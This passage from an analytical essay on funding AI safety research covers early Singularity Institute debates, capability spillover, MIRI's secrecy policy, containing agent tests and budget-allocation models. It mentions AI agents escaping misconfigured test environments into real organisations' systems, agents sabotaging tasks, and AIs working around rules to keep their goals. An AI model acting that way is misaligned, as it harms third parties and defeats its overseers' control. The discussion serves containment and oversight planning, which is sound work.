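A grant to build a general AI system may help researchers learn how to make such systems safe, but it may also help someone build a dangerous one sooner. A funder has to subtract that harm from the estimated good the money would do.

The Singularity Institute, which became MIRI in 2013, took both sides of this question within a few years. In 2008 it helped provide initial funding for OpenCog, an open-source AGI project led by Ben Goertzel, who took the title of director of research at the Institute. The Institute later dropped the project. By 2010 people influenced by the Institute were filling the comments on Goertzel's blog with warnings that he would kill everyone if he succeeded.

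### The case for theory first

Goertzel answered them that October in an essay that IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, also published. He had never found the Institute's argument set out clearly, so he pieced it together himself:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values could soon lose all respect for them.
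3. Once an AI is intelligent enough, it will probably improve itself very quickly (a "hard takeoff"), and people will have little hope of stopping it.
4. A hard takeoff will very probably end in disaster unless it starts from a system that somebody has proved to be friendly.
5. Building advanced AGI without such a proof is therefore likely to kill everyone.

Goertzel accepted that the conclusion followed from the premises. He found the claim about random minds fairly plausible but doubted the other three premises. The fourth premise is also so close to the conclusion that it can hardly persuade anyone who doesn't already agree.

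Luke Muehlhauser, who had recently become the Institute's executive director, returned to the subject with Goertzel in early 2012 in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*. Goertzel recalled asking Anna Salamon, one of the Institute's researchers, why she thought AGI built without a theory of friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. By his account, she gave the argument about random minds, and when he replied that nobody was proposing to build one, she said only that there was some risk and people should be careful. Muehlhauser conceded that many people at the Institute held the stronger view and that nobody had published a clear formal argument for it.

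Goertzel's reply about random minds has become somewhat weaker since then. He pictured designers giving an AI a friendly-looking set of goals and then raising it with care. Deep learning developers instead train a network until it behaves well on the examples they have. This isn't choosing a network at random, but the developers don't write its goals, and networks with quite different goals might also behave well on those examples.

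The Institute also had an argument that didn't depend on random minds. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had pointed out that some intermediate aims, such as preserving one's goals, would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), Muehlhauser thought that any system intelligent enough to plan would tend to adopt these aims, and would find ways around rules that got in its way. Goertzel replied that "a wide range" of goals needn't include those of the AIs people actually build.

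Goertzel was right about the logic, but his alternative was no better supported. He thought a superintelligence would be unlikely to keep a goal as pointless as calculating the digits of pi. One reader pointed out that some people happily devote their lives to pi, and Goertzel admitted that on both sides "reason is far weaker than intuition".

He also observed that a rough intuition is often enough to start a project, but stopping someone else's takes a very strong argument. Funders don't need such a strong argument, because rejecting a grant application doesn't ban the work, and they reject most applications on much weaker grounds. If a funder gives each of the three premises Goertzel doubted an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is about 51%. That is too low to claim that Goertzel's work would almost certainly kill everyone, but it would be an excellent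 reason not to fund it.

### The case for building first

Goertzel agreed that the ethics of AGI was a very important problem. His own argument, in the essay at IEET, went roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can prove in advance that a practical AGI will be safe.
2. Progress from early AGI to anything capable of a hard takeoff will be fairly gradual.
3. Researchers can therefore build early systems, such as artificial toddlers and robot maids, and study their ethics along with their abilities.
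4. People can then decide, knowing much more, whether to continue, pause, or build an AI to guard against dangerous technology.
5. Building early systems is therefore the best way to learn how to make AGI safe.

His reasons for the first premise were partly practical. A proof needs a precise definition of safety, and people mostly understand their own values without being able to state them. He also expected any general intelligence with limited computing power to be somewhat unpredictable. He had sketched a design called GOLEM that might be provably safe, but it needed far too much computing power to build.

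The fourth premise is hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay. Goertzel wrote that humanity wasn't going to halt technological progress voluntarily, whatever he or anyone else did. If so, researchers who learn from an early system that the next one would be dangerous may be unable to stop anyone from building it. He also worried more about malicious people using early AGI than about a hard takeoff, yet OpenCog was open source, so those people could have used it too.

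Later events have supported part of Goertzel's case. AI improved through a long series of working systems, and researchers learned things from them that theory alone couldn't have shown, such as how a model exploits errors in a reward. But most of these lessons came from large language models, which companies built for their own reasons. A safety funder today gets much of the benefit Goertzel described without paying for the system, so his argument supports grants to study existing models more strongly than it supports grants to build new ones.

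*Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (2012) discusses a more radical version. Pei Wang, an AGI researcher at Temple University, defined intelligence as the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. An intelligent system's goals would therefore change with its experience, whatever goals its designers gave it. He concluded that safety would depend mostly on educating the system, and that people would learn how to educate it by interacting with "baby AGIs", much as parents learn with children.

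Muehlhauser replied that some safety research didn't need an AGI to work on, such as finding out what people want in a form a machine could use. Wang had also written that greater safety could come only from more research on all related topics. Muehlhauser asked whether this applied to Ron Fouchier's work altering the H5N1 bird flu virus, and whether scientists should try to make the virus even deadlier to people for the sake of safety. Wang answered only that nobody yet had the evidence to ask AI researchers to slow down.

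Wang's premises may support the opposite policy. One reader observed that parents often fail, and that an AGI would lack the physical limits and predictable drives that keep most badly raised people in check. If Wang is right that no design can make an AGI safe, a funder has less reason to pay for safety theory, but also less reason to pay for AGI. Another reader thought an AI that turned out as well as the average person would be good enough, but a third asked how dangerous the average person would be with superhuman power.

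### Karnofsky's critique

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought the Institute's theory might itself be dangerous. GiveWell (2010) had described the risks and benefits of AI as enormous but doubted that the Institute was a good place to donate. Karnofsky (2012) later explained why in detail.

Karnofsky supposed that the Institute had built a vastly superhuman AGI, written what it considered an airtight argument that the system was friendly, and got 100 of the world's best-qualified people to check it. He still put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90%. He argued that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and correct the mistakes. He quoted a comparison with cryptography, where researchers with decades of practice still find that a proof of security is wrong or that it used the wrong definition of "secure".

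This is a good argument against switching on such a machine, but it isn't enough reason to reject the theory. If somebody is going to switch one on anyway, and the chance of disaster is 99% without the theory and 90% with it, the theory is extremely valuable. To reject it, Karnofsky also needed a safer alternative.

Karnofsky's alternative was to build tools instead of agents. A tool works out which action would best serve some purpose and shows it to the user, whereas an agent carries the action out itself. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver is free to ignore. Karnofsky thought nearly all software could work this way, and that a general AI tool could help people test ideas for a safe agent. The Institute seemed to assume that AGI would be an agent, so he concluded that its work would increase the risk, if it affected the risk at all.

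One reader of Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* replied that if people follow a complicated plan without understanding it, the machine that wrote the plan has as much influence as one that acts. Another, a system administrator, described routinely writing a program to answer a question and, once it was reliable, letting it act with as little human input as possible. Language models have followed a similar path from answering questions to acting as software agents. Karnofsky's distinction was useful, but developers had strong reasons not to keep to it.

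Karnofsky had considered that people might build agents to gain power over their rivals. He argued that anyone so reckless wouldn't slow down to apply a theory of friendliness, so the remedy was better security. But today's agents come mostly from companies that also employ safety researchers, who might have used a relevant theory if one had existed. The companies built agents largely for commercial reasons, so it is hard to argue that the Institute's theory led them to do it.

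He also thought there was more than a 90% chance that the Institute's distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would prove irrelevant or meaningless. Tallinn and Karnofsky (2011) had discussed the problem of timing a year earlier. Jaan Tallinn wanted the Institute to develop "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AGI down if it behaved abnormally, but he admitted that such tools were hard to value so far in advance. Karnofsky compared some of the Institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use.

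Karnofsky advised donors to withhold money from the Institute and, if they cared about the cause, to save it in a fund for reducing existential risks such as human extinction. Muehlhauser had read a draft and agreed that the complaints were either correct or ones the Institute hadn't clearly answered. Karnofsky later led Open Philanthropy, which began funding MIRI in 2016.

Karnofsky (2016) recalled that most of MIRI's supporters had argued instead that the goal was so important that even an infinitesimal chance of success would make MIRI the best charity. He rejected this argument, and a funder weighing danger has another reason to reject it. Anyone who lets a tiny chance of enormous benefit decide a grant must also count tiny chances of enormous harm, and almost any AI grant has some chance of both.

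### Measuring capability spillover

Safety grants may make AI more powerful, even though most don't pay for an attempt at AGI. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) proposed judging safety research by whether it improves the balance between safety and general capabilities. On this view, a method that makes a model safer only by making it better at everything hasn't helped, since ordinary AI research would have done the same. They also designed "X-Risk Sheets", which researchers can fill in to analyse how a paper affects existential risk. A funder could ask for something similar with each application.

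Suppose 1,000 people work on AI safety, and a project makes dangerous AI arrive one day sooner. Together they lose 1,000 working days, or about four years of one person's work. If a day of their time is as useful as a day on the project, the project has to contribute more than four person-years of safety research to be worthwhile. It may have to contribute considerably more, because safety research could be especially valuable in the last days before dangerous AI, when researchers can study the models most like it.

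The balance is easiest to assess when the safety work does little for ordinary users. A detector for unusual inputs, one of the examples Hendrycks and Mazeika use, can warn an operator that a model is handling something unfamiliar without making the model better at its job. A funder can screen a proposed safety metric by checking how existing models score on it. If the scores simply rise with general ability, a grant to raise them may really be funding capability work.

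Training on human feedback shows how hard it can be to separate a safety benefit from added capability. Researchers concerned about alignment developed it to get models to do what people want, and it also made OpenAI's early summarising model more useful. A model that follows instructions is both easier to control and a better product. The same training produced both benefits, so a funder couldn't have paid for either alone.

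One critic of the proposal argued that refusing to fund any safety work that improves capabilities would exclude human feedback and much research on robustness, which helps models cope with unfamiliar or hostile conditions. Funders, in the critic's view, would give up realistic approaches to safety in return for small delays. The objection works against an absolute ban, but Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed a comparison.

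The ratio of safety to capability isn't enough to choose between projects. If project A adds 10 units of safety and 1 of capability, while project B adds 30 and 10, A has the better ratio, 10 to 1 against 3 to 1. But if a unit of capability does as much harm as a unit of safety does good, B has the larger net benefit, 20 against 9. If a unit of capability does three times as much harm, B's net benefit falls to zero and A's is still 7. The choice therefore depends on how harmful faster progress is, which a funder has to judge because nobody has units like these.

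A simpler rule is not to pay for larger or more capable models just to study their dangers sooner. Ajeya Cotra followed this rule when she excluded making models larger from her proposed experiments. Researchers can work with existing models and prepare experiments for the next ones. Funding a technique also adds very little danger if companies would have developed it next month anyway.

### When theorists keep their results secret

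Theory can also speed up AI development. A better account of how an agent should reason may help someone build a more capable agent, much as Shannon's description of perfect chess helped programmers build stronger chess programs. Goertzel pointed out that anyone who fully accepted the Institute's fears should avoid both practical projects and publishing theories of how to build AGI.

MIRI eventually adopted a similar policy. In November 2018, Nate Soares announced that it would keep most new results internal unless it had a specific reason to release them. MIRI worried that its research might contribute to capabilities, and it wanted its researchers to be able to pursue an idea without first deciding whether it would be safe to share.

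The policy made it much harder for outsiders to judge MIRI's work. If an organisation publishes nothing whether it succeeds or fails, donors can learn nothing from its silence. Open Philanthropy made its 2019 and 2020 grants, which totalled $10.35m, after the announcement. When Soares wrote in December 2020 that the research push begun in 2017 had largely failed, most donors had to rely on MIRI's own account of a programme they had never been able to examine.

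Suspicions of this kind predated the policy. An outsider can't tell whether someone is withholding a dangerous result or has no result. In the first dialogue, Muehlhauser and Goertzel mentioned hints from people around the Institute that it had great unpublished discoveries. Goertzel somewhat doubted this but couldn't rule it out. In the comments on the second dialogue, one reader argued that it would be dangerous to formally describe an AI that turns everything into paperclips, and another called this a "dog ate my homework" excuse.

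Confidential review can help. Paul Christiano and Daniel Dewey assessed logical induction for Open Philanthropy before MIRI published it, and a funder could make such access a condition of a grant. But few people are qualified to review this work, and other donors can't check their verdict. A theorist could also give the funder sealed, dated predictions of what the research will achieve, to be opened when the grant ends. The predictions wouldn't show whether a secret theorem was important, but they would make it harder to redefine success afterwards.

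Secrecy also hinders safety work, because other researchers can't find mistakes in an unpublished result or build on it. For each result withheld, a funder should want a reason specific enough for a confidential reviewer to assess, since "it might help someone" applies to nearly everything.

### Funders who want faster progress

Some funders count the same spillover as a benefit. ARC Prize (2024) launched a contest worth more than $1m for open-source progress on a benchmark of general intelligence. It argued that progress towards AGI had stalled, that larger language models wouldn't be enough, and that leading laboratories had become secretive. It said open competition would produce more new ideas and spread them among small companies as well as large ones. ARC Prize also complained that regulators were considering obstacles to research because they wrongly believed AGI was imminent.

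The argument for openness is reasonable, since researchers in many places built on one another's work to produce the methods behind language models. The claim that progress had stalled soon became out of date, as later scores on the same benchmark showed. The contest's aims are also in some tension with its advice to regulators. If regulators can relax because nobody knows how to build AGI, they have less reason to relax each time the contest brings AGI closer. Nobody can withdraw a solution after a winner has released it.

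Goertzel argued for speed because AGI could cure diseases and help people live much longer, so people would die during a delay whom it could have saved. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. Suppose AGI would prevent all these deaths as soon as it arrived. A year's delay would then save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of AGI killing everyone by more than about 0.75 percentage points. The threshold would be lower if AGI prevented only some of these deaths, or if the calculation included future generations.

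So a funder who wants faster progress can accept that there is some risk, but has to believe that extra time would reduce it very little, perhaps because nobody can do useful safety research until more capable systems exist. ARC Prize's launch statement made no such argument.

### Paying for agents and tests after 2026

Tests carry their own risks. In 2026, AI agents from more than one developer reached the computer systems of real organisations during misconfigured tests. This happened without superintelligence or a hard takeoff. The developers learned something important about their systems, as Goertzel would have expected, but some of the harm fell on organisations that had never agreed to take part.

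This matters to philanthropic and public funders because they pay for the same kinds of work. AISI's bounties, for example, covered both evaluations and agent scaffolding. Better scaffolding gives a more realistic picture of what a model can do, but it also makes the model more capable if the scaffolding is used outside the test.

Hendrycks and Mazeika describe reliability in "nines". If p is the chance that a system works properly, the number of nines is −log₁₀(1 − p), so 99.9% is three nines. Suppose a test environment has a 99.9% chance of containing an agent in each run, and failures are independent. Over 1,000 runs, the chance of at least one escape is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. With four nines, it falls to about 10%. A grant that funds many tests should therefore require much stronger containment than one that funds a small demonstration.

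Failures in a misconfigured test aren't independent. If somebody leaves a route to the internet open, it is open in every run, and a thousand successful trials of a different setup are no evidence that this one is safe. Hendrycks and Mazeika list several principles from older safety-critical industries that help with this. Designers should put several defences between a system and the outside world, give it no more access than its task requires, and make it fail safely. In a grant for testing agents, this could mean using imitation targets, removing real passwords from the test machines, and having someone other than the test's designer try to break out before the agent runs.

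Tallinn's tripwires are also much easier to assess now than in 2011. An engineer can run one on a current agent and count how often it catches attempts to leave the test environment and how often it stops harmless work. A funder could pay for this as a separate project, since many test builders need the same tool.

All this makes tests more expensive and may rule out some applicants. A university group with two engineers is unlikely to contain an agent better than a leading AI company can, and the companies' own precautions failed. Funders could pay for a few shared, well-secured facilities where small groups could run their tests. This would keep independent researchers involved, though a mistake at one could affect everyone's tests at once. For agents that can attack other computers, the grant should also state who can stop a run, who must be told about an escape, and who pays for damage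 to outside organisations.

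## Splitting a budget between theory and systems

Funders usually have more good proposals than money, even after rejecting the ones that look too dangerous, so they have to decide how much of the budget should go to theory. The three funding rounds described here, one from 2015 and two from 2025, handled this quite differently. None announced a fixed share for theory, so the split depended on who applied, what work the funders encouraged in their calls for proposals, and what the reviewers felt able to judge.

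### The Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on dangers from powerful technologies, ran what Open Philanthropy called the first formal request for proposals in AI safety. Elon Musk had given FLI $10m, and it planned to spend about $6m of that on the round. Nearly 300 teams applied and 37 won grants. FLI's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives the total as $6.5m, while its *2015 Annual Report* (2016) gives $7.1m. The higher figure is close to the planned $6m plus the $1,186,000 that Open Philanthropy added so FLI could fund all the strongest proposals.

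One of the winning teams planned to develop theory while building small models. It compared its plan to the work of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who in 1903 described a multistage rocket and derived the equation for a rocket's motion in ideal conditions. Another team wanted to write software agents that could get around the obstacle Löb's theorem creates for an AI judging its successor. Researchers had proposed partial solutions on paper, but these were hard to test with the available proof software.

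The Swiss laboratory IDSIA won a grant to do nearly the opposite. It argued in its proposal that proofs about self-improving machines depend on unrealistic assumptions and face an obstacle in Löb's theorem. IDSIA proposed a system that would make small, reversible changes to itself and keep the ones that experience supported. Funding both teams gave FLI some protection in case it was wrong about proofs.

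A good deal of the money went to neither theory nor systems. Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* reports that $1.5m was for a research centre on AI strategy and policy, run by Oxford and Cambridge. Other grants paid for workshops and for a one-day summit on AI and jobs.

Open Philanthropy welcomed the variety because it thought nobody could yet be confident about which research would matter. But it noticed that deep learning, which soon came to dominate AI, was somewhat under-represented, and it suspected that the competition's rules were partly to blame. FLI had told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Several applicants considered withdrawing because the application was long and the money modest, and some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the two stages. A small grant is probably easier for a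 theorist to accept than for a team that has to pay engineers and buy computing time.

The Future of Life Institute planned to hold back the remaining $4m for whichever areas turned out to be most promising (*$11M AI safety research program launched*, 2015). Spreading money widely and concentrating it later is sensible if the early grants show which areas deserve more. Open Philanthropy doubted that they would. It expected most of the benefit to come from the field's long-term growth, and didn't think it could confidently judge how well the projects were going.

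### Open Philanthropy's 2025 call

Ten years later, Open Philanthropy had firmer preferences. Four of the 21 areas in its $40m call for proposals were wholly or partly theoretical, and it set different conditions for each (Open Philanthropy, 2025).

| Area | Standing | What Open Philanthropy asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating rare misbehaviour from a model's internal signals | Favoured | Preferably, test cases in which simple sampling can check the estimate |
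| Why trained networks generalise as they do | Neither favoured nor discouraged | Realistic assumptions, checked against real neural networks |
| Clearer concepts of AI risk, including the theory of agency | High bar | Deep knowledge of earlier work; for agency, a record of progress on philosophical problems |
| New approaches to aligning superintelligence | High bar | A strong record, and a good case that the central problems are tractable |

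The favoured area shows what kind of theory Open Philanthropy wanted. If an AI agent sabotages its work in one task out of a million, a tester would need to run about three million tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once. Theorists hope to estimate the rate from the structure of the network's internal signals instead. They can check the method on behaviour common enough to count, then apply it to rarer behaviour.

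Open Philanthropy thought researchers should generally use experiments to answer questions about today's models. It made an exception for questions about all possible inputs or outputs, because experiments can't test them all. It also expected theory to become more necessary as models improved, partly because people might have reason to distrust the models' outputs.

It set a high bar for the theory of agency because the subject had "an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability". But it said the same of attempts to design more transparent language models, which is engineering. The high bar was evidently meant for any work, theoretical or not, that attracts clever people and produces little.

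Open Philanthropy also admitted that it might lack the expertise to tell useful proposals in these areas from useless ones. That is a good reason for it to be cautious, but a funder with better reviewers could reasonably set a lower bar. For new approaches to superintelligence, Open Philanthropy offered to consider planning grants of three or six months. Applicants could use that time to work out a full proposal, which gives the funder a cheap way to learn more before deciding.

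The call didn't set a separate budget for each area. Dividing $40m equally among 21 areas would have given the four in the table about $7.6m, but the markings suggest that Open Philanthropy didn't want an equal division. The totals it has published since don't show how much of the money went to theory. The call was large for its time. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy had funded about $12m of technical alignment and oversight projects the year before. The funder's own total of $168m for 2024 covers a much broader category.

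### The Alignment Project

UK AISI and its partners launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15m. They looked for neglected work, and AISI described its list of subjects as "areas that we think the AI safety community currently underrates". AISI's *Our priority research areas* arranges the subjects by discipline, roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical.

More than 800 applications arrived from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* explains that staff judged each on relevance, feasibility, innovation, "actionability" and the team's ability. They shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and sent the full proposals to expert reviewers and a moderation board. The project funded 60, about 7.5% of the applications, compared with about 12% in FLI's round. Funding had by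 then grown to £27m, an average of £450,000 per award.

The table classifies seven of the 60 awards by what the researchers propose to produce, because AISI doesn't sort the awards into theory and systems. AISI's announcement describes three awards. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, Toulouse School of Economics' *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026) and CIFAR (2026), a Canadian research organisation that helps fund the project, describe others.

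| Researchers | Proposed product | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio | An AI in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them | System |
| Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, economists | Models of how an AI adapts to its users and what it should remember | Theory |
| Alex Smolin and Piotr Dworczak, economists | A study of how to design dealings between people and AI that may be misaligned | Theory |
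| Ben Van Roy | A mathematical model of misalignment | Theory |
| Linglong Kong | A statistical framework for judging whether corrective training can be trusted | Theory |
| Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli | A more predictable way to train networks, tested at a meaningful scale | Both |
| Yonatan Kahn | Simulated physics data for testing theories of how networks learn | Both |

Four of the seven awards are for theory and only one is clearly for a system. They aren't a random sample, since AISI chose its three examples to show its portfolio's range and universities tend to publicise their own professors. The labels for Van Roy's project and for Smolin and Dworczak's are based largely on their titles. Still, it would be surprising if theory had as small a place among the other 53 awards as it had in Open Philanthropy's call.

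The advisers may be part of the reason. Two of the seven that UK AISI lists, the computer scientists Andrea Lincoln and Shafi Goldwasser, specifically praise the search for provable guarantees. But the list also includes Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI control lab Redwood Research.

UK AISI had promised to open a second round in the summer of 2026. By August, AISI's *The Alignment Project* stated, without giving a reason, that a similar programme was unlikely that year, although AISI expected to offer other academic grants. An economist or physicist who has just moved into alignment on a first grant therefore can't count on a second from AISI.

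### Reasons to fund both

Uncertainty is the most common reason for funding both theory and systems, and it was Open Philanthropy's main one in 2015. But uncertainty alone doesn't justify splitting a budget. Suppose each extra $1m adds 3 percentage points to the chance of a useful result if spent on systems and 2 points if spent on theory, however much has already gone to either. A funder who wants as many useful results as possible should then spend the whole budget on systems, even if both figures are very uncertain.

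Funding both theory and systems makes sense because returns usually fall as spending on either one grows. The first $1m for systems goes to the best team with the best idea, and the thirtieth goes to a team the funder would have rejected earlier. At some point the best unfunded theorist is a better choice. Uncertainty strengthens the case for funding both when a small grant can show whether an approach deserves a larger one.

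Replaceability can change a funder's choice even when their opinion of the research stays the same. Soon after Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI, one donor gave to MIRI for the first time, while still unconvinced that its theory was what AI safety needed. The donor had previously thought it more urgent to connect AI safety to mainstream AI research. By then that work was growing quickly and was shorter of people than of money, while MIRI had recently missed its fundraising target. The donor guessed that this favoured MIRI by a factor of 5 to 20 for someone giving money instead of labour. That reasoning seems sound, but less than a year later Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75m, which must have greatly reduced the value of the next small donation.

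AI companies' spending is the largest reason to think about replaceability now. A company that sells software agents has to stop them from making obvious mistakes, so a philanthropic grant for the same purpose may achieve very little. Open Philanthropy took this into account when it set conditions for engineering work in its 2025 call. On jailbreaks and unintentional misalignment, it wanted cases in which a model competently pursued a forbidden goal, and it excluded ordinary blunders because it expected developers to fix those as they made models more capable. It also wanted to fund work on models that do more of their reasoning in readable text, but only if applicants went further than companies already had reason to go.

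A funder can therefore avoid duplicating the companies' work without moving money to theory. Companies also pay for some theory. OpenAI's £5.6m is about a fifth of the total funding for the Alignment Project, which seems to lean towards theory. So it is too simple to say that companies will pay for systems and philanthropists should pay for theory.

Field-building affects the split because a funder that wants to bring new people into AI safety has to offer them work they can do. An economist who studies incentives can start on a theory of how people should supervise AI almost immediately, but might need years of training to build a good monitor for software agents. In 2015, Open Philanthropy was willing to fund some projects that might have found money elsewhere, partly because it worried that rejection would discourage talented applicants from working on AI safety.

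A member of MIRI's board went further, arguing that researchers in a young field should have secure funding independent of any institution and choose their own problems. She accepted that the typical researcher might get less done, but expected the best results to be more valuable. This would leave the split between theory and systems to the researchers. They know more than a funder about which questions look promising, but they are also the most exposed to the intellectual appeal that Open Philanthropy warned about.

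### Reasons to concentrate

A funder that pays for a little of everything may give nobody enough. If $10m funds ten researchers for five years, it funds 50 for one year, and they may spend part of that year applying for their next grant.

Coefficient Giving took the opposite approach and granted $160m to one organisation, Resolution. That is more than four times what the Alignment Project is dividing among 60 projects. The Alignment Project's £27m is worth about $36m at the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's gift. Resolution can hire both theorists and engineers and adjust the balance between them as they learn. But its founders' views will influence nearly everything it does, and Coefficient won't have 59 other projects to compare it with.

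Expertise is another argument for concentration. Open Philanthropy admitted that it might not recognise a good proposal, which suggests that a funder could do better by specialising. A funder that knows deep learning could spend all its money on systems and leave theory to one that employs mathematicians. This works only if the second funder exists and has enough money. The Alignment Project came close to filling that role for one round.

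Small donors also have less need to diversify than large ones. If a field receives hundreds of millions of dollars a year, a $20,000 gift hardly changes how much the next dollar would accomplish anywhere in it. The donor can give it all to the best opportunity and rely on other donors for variety. Coefficient can't reason this way because it provides more than half of the money in the field.

A portfolio that includes both theory and systems may also be less diversified than it looks, because the projects can share assumptions. For example, a theory of how language models generalise and a monitor for language-model agents could both be useless if AGI turns out to be very different from a language model. A funder worried about that possibility needs projects that depend on different assumptions.

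### A worked allocation

A simple model shows how these reasons can affect a budget. All the inputs are invented. Suppose the chance of a useful result is

p(1 − e^(−x/k)),

where x is the money spent in millions of dollars. The chance rises with x but never exceeds p. The other number, k, is a measure of how much money the work can absorb. Once the field has spent k, it has about 63% of the chance that unlimited money would buy.

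Suppose theory has p = 0.10 and k = $5m, and systems have p = 0.40 and k = $40m. Systems are four times as likely to succeed with unlimited money, but theory is much cheaper. A success in either is worth the same, and the funder has $40m.

To find the best split, the funder compares what the next $1m would add in each case. This is the slope of the curve, (p/k)e^(−x/k). At the start it is 0.10/5 = 0.02 for theory and 0.40/40 = 0.01 for systems, so the first dollars should go to theory. The return on theory then falls quickly and reaches 0.01 after about $3.5m. From there the funder should spend on both and keep the two returns equal. If theory gets x, systems get 40 − x, and the returns are equal when

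0.02e^(−x/5) = 0.01e^(−(40 − x)/40).

Taking logarithms gives 0.693 − x/5 = −1 + x/40, so x = 1.693/0.225, or about $7.5m. Systems get the other $32.5m.

| Division of the $40m | Expected number of useful results |
|---|---|
| All on theory | 0.100 |
| All on systems | 0.253 |
| $20m each | 0.256 |
| $7.5m on theory, $32.5m on systems | 0.300 |

An even split is barely better than spending everything on systems, because the extra money for theory adds few results. But the funder doesn't have to get the split exactly right. Giving theory $5m or $10m instead of $7.5m lowers the expected number of results by only about 1%.

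If others already spend $80m on systems, the funder's first dollar for systems adds much less, because it comes on top of that $80m. Systems will receive 120 − x in total, so the −1 in the equation becomes −3, and x rises to 3.693/0.225, or about $16.4m. This more than doubles theory's share of the budget, even though the funder's opinion of theory hasn't changed.

If theory's p is instead halved to 5% and nobody else spends anything, theory's budget falls by only about two-fifths, to about $4.4m, because the first few million dollars are still worth spending. Theory gets nothing only if its p falls below about 1.8%. If other funders spend $80m on systems, that threshold drops to about 0.25%. A funder who shares Daniel Dewey's doubts about agent foundations might therefore still fund a little of it if others were spending heavily on systems.

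The best allocation for a very small budget differs from that for a large one. In the original example, a funder with less than $3.5m should spend all of it on theory if nobody else is funding theory. If somebody else has already spent $10m on theory, the same funder should spend everything on systems.

The results depend on k as much as on p, and nobody has measured k for either kind of work. If theory's k were $20m instead of $5m, its budget would fall from $7.5m to about $4.1m. A theorist who says a subject needs 20 years of patient funding is in effect claiming a high k, which in this model counts against the subject.

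The model also treats all successes as equally valuable. If a success in theory were worth three times as much as one in systems, theory should get about $12.4m. The model treats the two kinds of work as separate, though a theorem about training may be useless until an engineer applies it. If both had to succeed for either to matter, the best split would give theory about $11.2m regardless of the two values of p, and a funder who paid for only one kind of work would get nothing.

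The curve gives the first dollar the highest return, but a new laboratory has to hire people and buy equipment before it can do anything. If start-up costs are large, concentrating the money could be better than the split the equation produces. The model also leaves out field-building and any harm the work might do, and it assumes that other funders won't react. If they moved $10m out of theory because a new funder had put $10m in, theory would have no more money than before.

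It also leaves out time. One of the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants funded a more serious model that tried to include it, estimating what more money for AI safety would achieve depending on when human-level AI arrives and how people build it. The researchers expected direct safety work to be better if AI was coming soon, and theory and capacity-building to be better if it was further off. They also saw two things that push researchers towards near-term problems. People are better at answering questions close at hand, and researchers who join later can still work on distant problems but will be too late for near-term ones.

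### Project Hindsight and TRACES

History is the obvious place to look for better inputs. In the 1960s, two parts of the US government funded large studies of where useful technology had come from, and the studies reached nearly opposite conclusions.

In Project Hindsight, the Department of Defense examined 20 weapons systems, including missiles and a torpedo. Teams of scientists and engineers compared each system with earlier equipment and listed the research advances that explained the improvement. Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson, who led the study, reported in *Science* in 1967 that about 91% of some 700 advances were in technology and 9% in science. Only 0.3%, or about two, came from research done with no application in mind.

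This was unwelcome news for the National Science Foundation, which pays for a great deal of such research. It commissioned a study from the research institute of the Illinois Institute of Technology, published in 1968 as *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science*, or TRACES. TRACES followed five innovations back to their origins, including the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and the video tape recorder, and identified 341 important events. About 70% were basic research done without regard to eventual use, 20% were research with a practical aim, and 10% were development.

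Much of the difference came from how far back each study went. Hindsight mostly covered the 20 years or so after the Second World War, while TRACES went back about 50 years and sometimes further. In the TRACES cases, basic research peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation, and about 90% of it was complete ten years before the innovation.

TRACES counted roughly 239 basic research events and 102 others, so basic research made up 70% of the total. If it had covered only the last ten years, it would have counted about 24 of the basic research events. If all 102 of the others had fallen in that decade, basic research would have made up 19% of the total.

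Hindsight also understated the contribution of basic science because it compared new weapons with older equipment. If two generations of missile both use transistors, semiconductor physics doesn't explain why the newer one is better. Sherwin and Isenson accepted that the weapons depended on much older physics, but they didn't count it under their method.

TRACES covered only five innovations, and different ones might have depended less on science. Both studies also gave minor improvements the same weight as major discoveries. And both started from successful technology and worked backwards, so they left out research that led nowhere. Even if 70% of the events behind the pill were basic research, this doesn't tell a funder what fraction of basic research leads to anything like the pill. Neither study can therefore provide a value for p or an estimate of what the next $1m would achieve.

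The delays TRACES found are more useful to an AI safety funder. If AGI is 30 years away, there is time for new theory to become useful after a similar delay. If it is ten years away and the pattern holds, most of the basic research that will matter already exists, perhaps in another subject. The funder should then look for people who can apply it to AI, as Bergemann and Morris hope to do with the economics of incentives and information. Open Philanthropy acknowledged in its 2025 call that fundamental research often takes years or decades to become useful, but thought there might still be enough time for it to help.

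## Running open challenges and prizes

An open challenge lets a funder pay for an answer without knowing who will find it or how. One contributor to *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation* guessed that contests beat grants mainly when a sponsor can't easily identify the right researchers or can't tell whether they are working hard. But the funder has to write rules that will still make sense when an entrant does something unexpected.

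### Writing the rules

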